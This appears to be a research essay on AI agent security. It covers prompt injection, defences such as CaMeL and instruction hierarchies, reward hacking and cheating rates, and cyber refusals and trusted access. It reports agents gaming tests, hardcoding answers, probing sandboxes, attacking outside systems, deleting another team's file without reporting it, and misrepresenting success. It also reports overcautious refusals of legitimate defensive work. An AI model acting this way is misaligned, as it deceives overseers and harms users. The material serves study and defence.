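OpenAI teaches this order with exercises simple enough for a program to grade. A privileged message might tell the model to answer only "yes" or "no", while a less privileged one is written to elicit a longer answer. After this training, a version of GPT-5 Mini scored 0.95 on conflicts between system and user messages, up from 0.84. Its score on conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 0.86.

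A ranking only determines which instruction prevails when two conflict. If the developer of Daniel's email assistant had not prohibited acting on emails, his request for a confirmation would not have conflicted with any written instruction. Kariyappa and Suh (2026) address this in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* by counting any action beyond what a more privileged source has authorised as a conflict. That seems right, but the model then has to work out what has been authorised before it can apply the ranking.

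Models also follow the ranking least reliably when text returned by a tool conflicts with the user's instructions, which is the case that matters most for agents. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations and found overall compliance ranging from 32.9% to 97.8%. On average, models followed the system over the user 84.6% of the time, but followed the user over tool text only 69.6% of the time. Several models resisted instructions to take unauthorised actions better than instructions to change the language or facts of their answers, so an agent that never sends a forbidden email may still give its user a false summary.

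Knowing the ranking of instructions doesn't guarantee that a model will obey it either. Kariyappa and Suh told Gemma-4-31B, a Google model, to answer only in English, and later asked it for an answer in French. It kept to English 61.7% of the time when one unrelated exchange came between the two instructions, and never when eight did. Yet when they asked it whether the instructions conflicted, it was almost always right. Mythos 5 similarly called an attack harmful when asked, but attacked anyway. Having the model check its own input or output for conflicts helped considerably. On GPT-5.3, the better of these checks cut violations by 86% against fixed attacks, but by only 45% against attackers who adapted to the check.

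That drop is typical. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) shows that adaptive attacks, which are tailored to a specific defence, have defeated many published defences. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Some injections succeeded against every model, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Willison calls even stopping 99% of attacks a failing grade in security, because an attacker's job is to find the 1% that work.

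### Fixing the plan before reading the data

In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, published a defence called CaMeL that does not depend on the model's ability to resist injected instructions. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the agent between two models. A privileged model plans the work without ever seeing untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools.

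Willison illustrates CaMeL with a user who wants to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting. The privileged model sees only this request and writes a short program:

```
message = latest_email()
address = extract("Bob's address", message)
send_email(address, "Reminder: we meet tomorrow")
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line:

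1. It fetches the email and stores it under the name *message*. The privileged model never sees the contents.
2. It passes the email to the quarantined model, which can return only an address.
3. It tags each value with where the value came from and who may read it, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*. The address came from the email, so it inherits the email's tag as untrusted.
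4. Before sending anything, it runs a policy, a small piece of code that looks at the proposed action and the tags and allows or denies it. The policy might allow reminders to known addresses and require the user's approval for others.

Suppose the email contains an injected instruction to delete the user's files. The files aren't deleted, because the plan includes no deletion and the model that read the instruction can't delete anything. Like a parameterised query, the plan is complete before the untrusted text arrives, and the text can only supply values for it.

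The text can still fill the gap with a harmful value, such as an attacker's address, which is why CaMeL needs the tags. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses a version without the tags. In that version, an injection cannot add an action to the plan, but it can make the quarantined model copy private notes into a reply that the plan then sends.

Somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and Willison worries that users who must constantly approve actions will start approving everything. The policies also apply to only one action at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before it runs, which can enforce a rule such as getting approval before disconnecting a computer from the network.

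### What CaMeL costs

Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness vary widely. The survey *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard benchmark of office tasks with planted injections, at comparable task performance. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, but that the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the rival.

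Peters-Gill and colleagues tested newer models on a different benchmark of professional tasks and found that CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Differences in set-up may explain some of the disagreement. CaMeL's planner has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any of it, so Peters-Gill and colleagues first had to add a description of each tool's output format.

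Planning in advance is harder for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because the planner has to foresee every window that might appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) needed plans with about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 in AgentDojo. Their agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. A deceptive image on the screen could still steer it into the wrong branch of its plan.

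CaMeL's benefit is hard to measure for the best current models. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, and only 1.5% succeeded against Fable 5. The researchers warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might succeed. A developer who adopts CaMeL for such a model therefore gives up some usefulness for a guarantee against attacks that nobody has tried yet. That seems worthwhile for an agent that can move money, but not for one that can only suggest recipes.

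### Text that has authority

A more basic objection is that useful agents must sometimes do what untrusted text tells them. Suppose a user asks an agent to get an office printer working, and the agent finds the maker's repair manual online. The manual is untrusted text made up almost entirely of instructions, but an agent that refused to follow them could not do the job. CaMeL's planner could not do it either, because it would have to write the steps before any part of the system had read the manual. Foerster and colleagues acknowledge that designs of this kind struggle whenever untrusted data specifies the steps.

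The user's request gives the manual authority over the printer and nothing else. If one page also included an instruction to send the manufacturer a customer list, the agent should ignore it, even though it is in the same document and worded as a command like the rest. So the agent needs to distinguish text that has authority for a particular action from text that does not. A colleague's note that a meeting has moved may justify changing the calendar, but not cancelling the colleague's other meetings.

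Kariyappa and Suh make a similar point about an email from a stranger asking when a company will release its next model. If the user wants a summary, the question is data. If the user wants the agent to answer new emails, the question becomes a request the agent should handle, though a company rule against sharing project details still prevents it from giving the date.

David C recommends that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges, a rule that came out of a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. This works well for Daniel's email, since Daniel has no right to send messages from the user's account. It is too strict for the printer manual, because the printer's maker has no privileges on the office network and the rule doesn't account for the limited authority the user has given the manual.

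In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue that no fixed rule can be right in every case. They imagine an email that asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The email is a problem only if that claim is false. An agent that believes such claims will pay out on false ones, while an agent that ignores them will refuse refunds that were approved. An attacker can always make a false claim that would justify the action if it were true.

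They also tested models on 4,200 pairs of work emails. One email in each pair asserted authority, for example by claiming that company policy allowed the recipient's assistant to send acknowledgements. The other might only mention that an automated reply would be fine. The user had asked only for a summary, so the model should have sent nothing. Llama 3.3 replied to 54% of the emails that asserted authority and 50% of the others. A version trained to resist prompt injection did worse, at 88% and 85%. The claim of authority made little difference, so the models' main mistake was to overlook that the user had asked only for a summary. Neither model is among today's strongest, but the result shows that training against typical injections does not necessarily teach a model the limits of its task.

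The argument that agents will always fall for injections depends on the agent having no way to check the claim. A clerk who receives the refund request by letter can look in the approvals register or ask the head of department before deciding whether to believe it. An agent with access to the register could do the same, treating the email only as a reason to look. An attacker would then have to falsify the register, which is usually harder than writing an email. The argument does show that text cannot prove its own authority. Checking also takes time, and there is no register for many of the claims an agent meets, such as a client's complaint that he has waited since Monday.

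### Messages between agents

When one agent gives work to another, the second agent usually treats the first as its user. This can turn data into an instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. They planted an injection in a database that held job applications, and the user asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of some of the applications. The coordinator got them from a database agent, had its quarantined model summarise them, and pasted the summary into a request to a notification agent. The injection did not affect the first two agents' plans, but the notification agent received it as part of its user's request and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

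Each agent had followed its own rules. The researchers call this failure boundary laundering, and they prove that it can occur in practically any system where agents delegate to one another and at least one reads untrusted text. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, separates each message into an instruction ("send the recipient the attached content") and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Across five models, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with separately protected agents, and 0% with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL lowered task success by only about 3 percentage points more than ordinary CaMeL did.

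Multi-CaMeL requires a hierarchy in which every instruction can be traced to a user. The agents on OpenAI's message board had no such hierarchy when they accepted assignments from one another. Strictly separating data from instructions would have stopped them from accepting these assignments, but it would also have prevented any useful unplanned cooperation. Some agents signed their messages. A signature can show who wrote an order but not whether the writer had the right to give it.

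Even within a hierarchy, an agent should not gain authority by passing a request along. If Dana's travel agent asks a finance agent for a colleague's salary, the finance agent should refuse, because Dana isn't allowed to see it herself. Separating the channels doesn't ensure this, since the request may contain no untrusted data. The finance agent also needs to know that the request comes from Dana and what she is allowed to see.

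## Valid results and invalid shortcuts

An agent that takes orders only from the right people can still give them something they did not want. Most of an agent's work ends in a check, such as a set of tests, a scorer, or a manager who skims a summary. Let *P* be the set of submissions that pass the check, and *V* the set of submissions that do what the task was for, within its rules. Ideally the two sets would be identical, but in practice some good work fails the check, and some submissions pass it without doing the job. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) describes reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. Reward hacking therefore produces submissions in *P* but not in *V*.

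A scorer can only check whether a submission is in *P*, so training reinforces any method that gets a submission into *P*, including methods nobody would accept if they saw them.

### Two short programs

Suppose a developer asks an agent for a function that works out whether a year is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except that century years must be divisible by 400. She supplies three tests: the answer should be yes for 2024, and no for 2023 and 1900. The agent submits this:

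```
def is_leap(year):
    return year == 2024
```

The function passes every test but is useless, because it gets 23 of the 24 leap years between 2001 and 2100 wrong. More tests would not help if the agent could read them, because it could write the answers into the function. Hidden tests would help. If the developer kept back ten years picked at random from that century, there would be a more than 90% chance that at least one would expose the function.

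Next she asks for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. She expects a loop that adds them one by one, but the agent submits a formula:

```
def total(n):
    return n * (n + 1) // 2
```

She had not thought of this, but it is correct for every *n* and much faster than a loop, so it belongs to both *P* and *V*. A result is therefore not a cheat merely because the method was unexpected. But if she had set the exercise in a programming course to make students practise loops, the same line of code would fall outside *V*, so reading the code is not enough to tell whether it is valid.

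Developers have to distinguish valid results from invalid shortcuts across an enormous number of training tasks. OpenAI acknowledges that it often wants agents to find hidden efficiencies and shortcuts, which makes the boundary "difficult to draw during training".

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), the paper that introduced the hacking exam from the July incident, reports that GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags but used the assigned flaw for only 120 of them. Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 and used the assigned flaw for 157. In the other cases, the agent had usually come across a more powerful flaw nearby while studying the assigned one. Occasionally it decided that the assigned flaw was useless and searched the program for another. A company that had hired the agent to look for weaknesses would be pleased with either kind of find. Wang and colleagues consider these finds an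 important sign of capability, but they exclude them from the main score because they want to compare agents on the same flaw and because an agent may just remember a published weakness in old software.

Two AI judges apply this rule by reading the record of each run that captured a flag. On 58 runs labelled by human experts, one judge agreed with the experts on all 58 and the other on 56. The agents at OpenAI believed in July that they faced a check of this kind. Such a check can work well, but somebody has to pay for AI judges to read every successful run and for people to settle the cases where the judges disagree.

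### Tasks that nobody can solve

When a task is solvable, a pass leaves some doubt about how the agent got it. Suppose an agent solves a task honestly in a fraction *s* of its runs and passes by a shortcut in a fraction *c*. The share of its passes that are shortcuts is

c / (s + c)

With *s* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.05, about 8% of passes are shortcuts. If the task is harder and *s* falls to 0.05, half of them are. If the task is impossible, *s* is zero and every pass is a shortcut, even if passes are rare.

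This makes impossible tasks useful to researchers who want to measure cheating, but dangerous when they get into training by accident. In one common method of reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same task several times, and the training program compares each reward with the average. Suppose the model attempts an impossible task eight times, and one attempt cheats and earns a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0. The average is 1/8. Leaving out a scaling step, training reinforces the cheat with a weight of 7/8 and discourages each of the other attempts with a weight of 1/8, including any that honestly reported that the task could not be done. On a solvable task with four honest successes, three failures and one cheat, the average is 5/8, so training reinforces the cheat and each honest success with a weight of only 3/8. An impossible task does no such harm as long as every attempt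 earns 0, but when a cheat first succeeds, there are no honest successes for training to reinforce as well.

ExploitGym had tasks of this kind. Wang and colleagues warned that some of its flaws might not be exploitable, since they did not have a working solution for every task. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

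OpenAI calls the unsolved tasks a significant factor in leading the agents to probe their sandboxes and find the board, and therefore in the attack on Hugging Face. The ratio overstates the effect of impossibility itself, because some of the 198 tasks may just be very hard, and because an agent that solves its task has no reason to keep looking around, while a stuck agent may have a large budget left. OpenAI also found that the longer agents were allowed to work, the more likely they were to join the board.

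*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by AISI in July 2026, describes a similar accident, in which staff had misconfigured a hacking exercise so that it had no solution. The model tried to get into AISI's own evaluation systems by writing code and running it on an outside service, and this set off a security alert. AISI thinks the attempt could have succeeded against weaker systems. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that a challenge is solvable before they run it.

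### What training rewarded

After the July incident, OpenAI reviewed the chains of thought from training. In one case, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send inputs to the hidden library and compare the outputs with those of its own version. The agent found a flaw that let it write files on the system that held the library, used this to get the original code, and copied the code into its submission. The copy matched, so the agent earned a reward.

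Another agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site with an "updated" time of noon on a certain day. The site had no control for setting the time. The agent explored its environment, found that its browser ran with administrator rights, and used them to take over the machine and change the time. It was rewarded too, although the task may have had no permitted solution.

Most of the cheating OpenAI found was more ordinary, such as looking up answers on public websites or in a project's version history. But cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the incident, and out-of-bounds probing of the agents' surroundings also increased in at least one of those runs. These increases, together with cases in which probing clearly earned a reward, make it likely that the rewards were the cause. The increases alone would not prove this, because a model also finds more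 openings as it becomes more skilled.

Anthropic had trouble with its training tasks as well. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began writing notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that never mentioned one. The model had also learned to add excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward for honesty. By spring the company was producing training environments faster than it could check them. It froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems ranging from reward hacks to broken tasks. Human reviewers still sometimes dismissed an automated warning as a false alarm and left a faulty environment in training.

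### How often agents cheat

Published cheating rates run from under 1% to over 75%, largely because researchers measure different things.

AISI counted attempts to cheat, whether or not they led to a pass. It gave models hacking exercises with a defined scope and rules, and had another model check the record of each run for out-of-scope or prohibited actions. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, at 14.1% (67 of 475 runs), and Claude Mythos Preview the lowest, at 7.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack, had a rate of 12.6%. These rates are lower bounds, because the monitor may have missed some cases.

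AISI also asked the models about their cheating. They called it wrong less than half the time and often described it as allowed. Some may have misunderstood the rules and so failed to recognise the distinction. Others had considered in their chain of thought whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway, which looks more like giving the distinction too little weight. Often the models wrote no reasoning. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote none in 87% of its cheating cases.

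*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes ordinary coding problems and changes the tests to contradict the written specification. This makes the tasks impossible, which removes the need to interpret anyone's actions. For example, the specification might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to reject 7. An agent can pass by adding a line that treats 7 as a special case, but this breaks the specification, which the instructions told it to put first. Some agents rewrote the tests despite an order not to. Others made their function return an object that compares as equal to whatever the test checks it against.

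GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks in large software projects where one test had been altered, but on only 2.9% of short problems altered in the same way. On a version of the short problems with openly contradictory tests, it cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% of the time when told to stop and explain any faulty test. The loosest instructions told the agent both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests. It could not do both, so calling its choice cheating seems harsh. The strict instructions left less room for that excuse on the large projects, but they only reduced GPT-5's cheating rate there from 66% to 54%.

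Zhong and colleagues also changed what the agent could do. When they hid the tests, successful cheating fell almost to zero, as the leap-year example would suggest, but performance on ordinary tasks fell too. Giving the agent a way to stop and ask for a human cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and that of o3, another OpenAI model, from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate fell much less. These models are all out of date, so the differences between conditions are more useful today than the rates.

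In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of current models. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results, gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models from one company can differ almost as much. Gray Swan reports a rate of 8.0% for Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon.

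Gray Swan's broad definition covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. A check of the disk would have passed because the space was free.

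A low score on such a test may partly measure how well a model recognises tests, since Fable 5.2 cheated much less in peralice's experiment when told it was in a benchmark. Records of real work avoid this problem, though they depend on somebody noticing the cheat. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. One agent, asked to convert a set of tests to a new format, deleted a test it could not get to work and reported that the conversion was complete.

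| Study | What the agents were doing | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking exercises with rules | An attempt to go outside the scope or break a rule | 7.8% to 14.1% of runs |
| Zhong and colleagues | Coding tasks whose tests contradict the specification | Any pass | 2.9% to 76% of tasks for GPT-5, with one altered test |
| Gray Swan | Ordinary tasks in 25 staged scenarios | Tampering, defeating the purpose of the task, or crossing a boundary | 0.8% to 62.8% of runs |
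| Zhang | Real coding work | Severe misrepresentation of success | About 2% of sessions |

### Cheating that spreads, and a label that limits it

Rewarding a model for cheating on coding tasks can lead it to misbehave in other ways too. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues that used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks open to reward hacks. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models that learned to cheat also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety research. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of misconduct produces many other kinds.

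MacDiarmid and colleagues then told the model in its training instructions that reward hacking was acceptable, a technique known as inoculation prompting. The model still learned to hack, but it did not develop the wider misconduct.

The instruction leaves the tests, the shortcut and the reward unchanged, but it changes *V*, because using the shortcut to pass no longer breaks a rule. A plausible explanation is that rewarding a model for the shortcut teaches it to be a rule-breaker only if the shortcut is forbidden, and otherwise teaches it just the shortcut. Similarly, a poker player can bluff every week without becoming a liar at work, because all the players have agreed that bluffing is part of the game.

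Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with a smaller open model, Llama 3.3. They trained it on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so that it could earn a reward only by cheating, and gave it hints about how to cheat. They then tested whether it would, for example, use blackmail to stop the launch of a system for detecting misalignment, or frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Misconduct rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to or where they told it during training that hacking counted as aligned behaviour.

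There is also evidence that cheating spreads in much stronger models. Anthropic trained an Opus-class model on 80 of its own training environments that were open to reward hacks. The model attacked outside systems in simulations, tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building biological weapons. Before this training, it had not gone as far in the simulated hacking scenarios.

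Jose and Stastny then tested whether a model could learn the label in advance. They trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a respectable way for developers to find faults. The model adopted this view, defended it in debate and judged its own hacks more leniently. It then became more misaligned than a model not trained on the documents. Misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in the four training runs with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 in the five runs without them. If the documents made no difference, the chance that those four runs would have the four highest scores is 1 in 126. Putting the label in the instructions therefore worked, but training the model until it professed the same belief did not. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the model's existing association between hacking and misconduct.

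### Objections to relabelling

Jose and Stastny, however, cite another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in the models it tested. They also note that the instruction can speed up reward hacking, so a developer who uses it may get a model that cheats more, even if the cheating does not spread to other behavior.

A more serious criticism is that relabelling hides the misconduct without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show how this can happen with a simpler remedy, mixing bad training examples with good ones. They trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model answered standard test questions normally, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user said they were bored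 on a fishing trip, compared with none for a road trip.

Models trained with inoculation prompting showed a similar effect. They behaved well until their instructions contained a sentence like the one used in training, then misbehaved again. Harmless sentences of a similar form could also trigger the misconduct, as could sentences with the opposite meaning. This suggests that the models responded partly to the sentence's form and not only to the permission it gave. If so, a model that seems to respect a distinction may have learned to associate certain phrases with certain behaviour.

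Dubiński and colleagues trained their models on fixed examples, whereas the models in Anthropic's study learned from their own attempts. When Dubiński's team came closer to Anthropic's conditions, by training on the model's own answers or including its reasoning, less hidden misconduct remained, but there was always some. They think inoculation prompting may still be worth using. Developers who use it should test the model with prompts that resemble its training, because a clean result on standard questions is weak evidence that no misconduct remains.

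### Labels that other agents read

An agent can also learn a label while it works, by seeing the verdict on another agent's submission. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using six leading models. The agents shared a record of their teammates' submissions. In the first round, 33% cheated when the record was empty and the instructions stated that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. Those instructions come close to defining *V* as *P*, so some agents may have thought the shortcut was allowed.

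The agents' behavior in the later results is harder to excuse. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated. In experiments that changed only the label, most agents still copied a cheat marked as rejected. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. The cheating also carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

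Vaid concludes that catching a cheat is not enough once other agents have seen it. The "rejected" label had some effect, but the agents also learned from the entry that a shortcut existed and how to use it. Deleting rejected work from the shared record would prevent this, but it would also leave honest agents without examples of what the reviewers will not accept.

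## Attackers and defenders

A description of a software flaw can help people exploit the flaw as well as repair it, so security specialists call such knowledge dual use.

Attackers and defenders differ in authorisation and purpose. A defender has the owner's permission and uses it to make the system safer, while an attacker has no permission or abuses it, like an employee who copies customer records to sell them. Both groups use largely the same techniques, such as writing exploits, reading malicious code and scanning networks for machines that respond. Some people meet only one of the two conditions for being a defender, such as a researcher who tests a stranger's website without asking and then tells the owner what she found.

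### What a request reveals

OpenAI gives an example of a defensive request that GPT-5.5 blocks by default. The user asks for a proof of concept, which is a small demonstration that a flaw is real. The flaw is a published one in React, a popular tool for building websites. OpenAI says the purpose is to check a repair in an authorised environment, but the request mentions neither the repair nor the environment, and an attacker could have typed the same words.

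Adding the missing context may not help. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests, all legitimate, from a competition in which American students defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned authorisation, for instance by saying "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), and 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers reworded the first group to remove such statements, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%.

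The models date from 2024, and the researchers counted vague answers as refusals, so these rates are a poor guide to current products. There is still some reason for the models' suspicion, because anyone can type a claim of authorisation. If attackers do so more often than defenders, the claim is evidence of an attack.

### The refusal of help to Hugging Face

After the July break-in, Hugging Face's responders first tried to reconstruct what the intruders had done with the help of leading AI models hosted by other companies. This required submitting large volumes of real attack commands and exploits, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face wrote that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker." *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

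The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It is open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it without the developer's filters. Hugging Face says its analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and running the model on its own machines kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside the company. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) calls this a trade-off, because a local model also doesn't get the provider's central updates.

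The attacking agents did not face this obstacle because OpenAI had turned off their classifiers for the exam. Hugging Face said that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, but it advised defenders to have a capable local model ready before an incident. Rob Lee, a former chief of research at SANS, a security training organisation, agrees, saying that the fallback should be a tested model rather than an exception process.

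On 21 July, eight days after Hugging Face locked out the last agents, OpenAI announced that it had added the company to its trusted-access programme, which gives verified defenders models with fewer restrictions. If Forlini is right about which models refused, access to OpenAI's models would not have stopped the refusals.

People had trouble with the same material. According to Lee, Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because its staff could not tell whether scattered code came from the exam or from real rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence.

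### Why most flagged requests are honest

Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is malicious, and that a filter catches 95% of malicious requests but also flags 2% of honest ones. Out of 100,000 requests, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Honest | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 flagged requests, about 4.5%, are malicious. If *m* is the share of all requests that are malicious, *t* the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* the share of honest requests that it flags, the malicious share of flagged requests is

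(m × t) ÷ (m × t + (1 − m) × f)

Catching every malicious request would raise the share of flagged requests that are malicious to only 4.8%. For that share to reach 50%, *f* would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1%.

The filter blocks 21 honest requests for each malicious one, so it is still worth having if answering a malicious request does more than 21 times as much harm as refusing an honest one. That is probably true of requests for a working exploit for a power station's controls, but not of requests to explain a line in a log.

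The 2% is also an average, and false alarms mainly affect people whose work resembles an attack. If security staff make 4% of the honest requests and receive all the false alarms, the filter blocks half of their requests. Hugging Face's responders were in this position because nearly everything they needed to submit came from an attack.

### Judging the content

The best argument for classifying requests by content is that a provider can apply the same rule to everyone, immediately, without trusting what people say about themselves. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes rating each request by how much of an attack the answer would perform, how much harm the attack could do, how much expertise the answer supplies, how much the answer would help a defender, and how often honest users make such requests.

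They would ignore stated intent. In their example, three leading models refused a request to search a company's cloud storage for passwords, download the files and delete the logs when it had an openly malicious introduction, but complied when the introduction was different. The models should probably have been wary both times, since defenders rarely need to delete logs. But ignoring intent entirely goes too far. An admission of malice deserves more weight than a claim to be a defender, because attackers have an obvious reason to pose as defenders and hardly anyone has a reason to pose as an attacker.

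The content of a request can help show how dangerous it is. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli et al., 2026) uses a flaw in PHP, a programming language for websites, to show how requests become more dangerous in stages. An analysis explains that the code handles certain errors badly, a proof of concept crashes PHP, and an exploit gives an attacker remote control of the server. Because proofs of concept vary widely, security experts rated them from 1, for only triggering the flaw, to 4, for achieving the attacker's goal with at most trivial changes.

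Saebo and colleagues tested the scale by asking two models to write exploits with and without a working proof of concept. A DeepSeek model's successes rose from 15 to 26 out of 27 when it was given a proof of concept rated 4, and from 14 to 17 out of 24 when it was given one rated 3. They therefore treated ratings of 3 and 4 as risky, along with all requests for exploits.

Five of the seven closed models in the study refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. Refusing this broadly excludes many defenders with fairly harmless needs, and it does little to stop an attacker who can use an open-weight model instead. The three open-weight models in the study rarely refused, and they completed 59% to 64% of the risky tasks that the researchers could check.

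Even experts disagree about where the line falls. Pairs of experts gave the same rating 52.5% of the time and agreed on whether a proof of concept was risky 82.4% of the time. Attackers can also split a job into requests that look harmless separately, or keep rewording a request. If a filter misses 5% of malicious requests and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 14 times has about a 51% chance of getting at least one request through. Suspending accounts after a few flagged requests would limit this, but it would also suspend many defenders.

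### Checking who is asking

Trusted access relies on evidence about the person instead of a guess about the text. The best-known version began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. It would instead give the model to Apple, Google, Microsoft and other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. By June, about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic added about 150 organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). But finding flaws is only part of the work, and in October Anthropic (2026) said that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

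OpenAI's programme admits more people. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to extend it to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. In October, Anthropic also widened access, moving Glasswing's members into the highest of three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules:

| Tier | Work it covers | Who may apply | Target for a decision |
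|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks to test security, writing exploits | Organisations | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | None |

The strongest argument for verification is that it lowers the base rate of malicious requests. Suppose that only 1 request in 100,000 from verified users is malicious. If a provider turned off the filter from the earlier example for 100,000 of these requests, it would probably let through one more malicious request and spare honest users about 2,000 refusals. The provider would also know whom to expel if something went wrong.

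The main burden falls on honest people who can't prove their status. Independent researchers can't get Red Team Access, however skilled they are. A small testing firm without recognised credentials needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, and a recent report, contract or client reference. In most cases, applicants must also accept data retention. Even a two-day wait may be too long during an attack as fast as the one on Hugging Face.

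The power to exclude people also becomes concentrated. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations that spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Governments can restrict access too. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the US administration to reverse its limits on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They feared the limits would weaken the country's defences.

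Another limit of verification is that it shows someone is a professional tester, but not that the owner of a particular server has agreed to a test. Anthropic asks companies with their own testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. OpenAI prohibits unauthorised testing by trusted users. These rules rightly distinguish attackers from defenders by whether a test is authorised, but they still depend on users following them.

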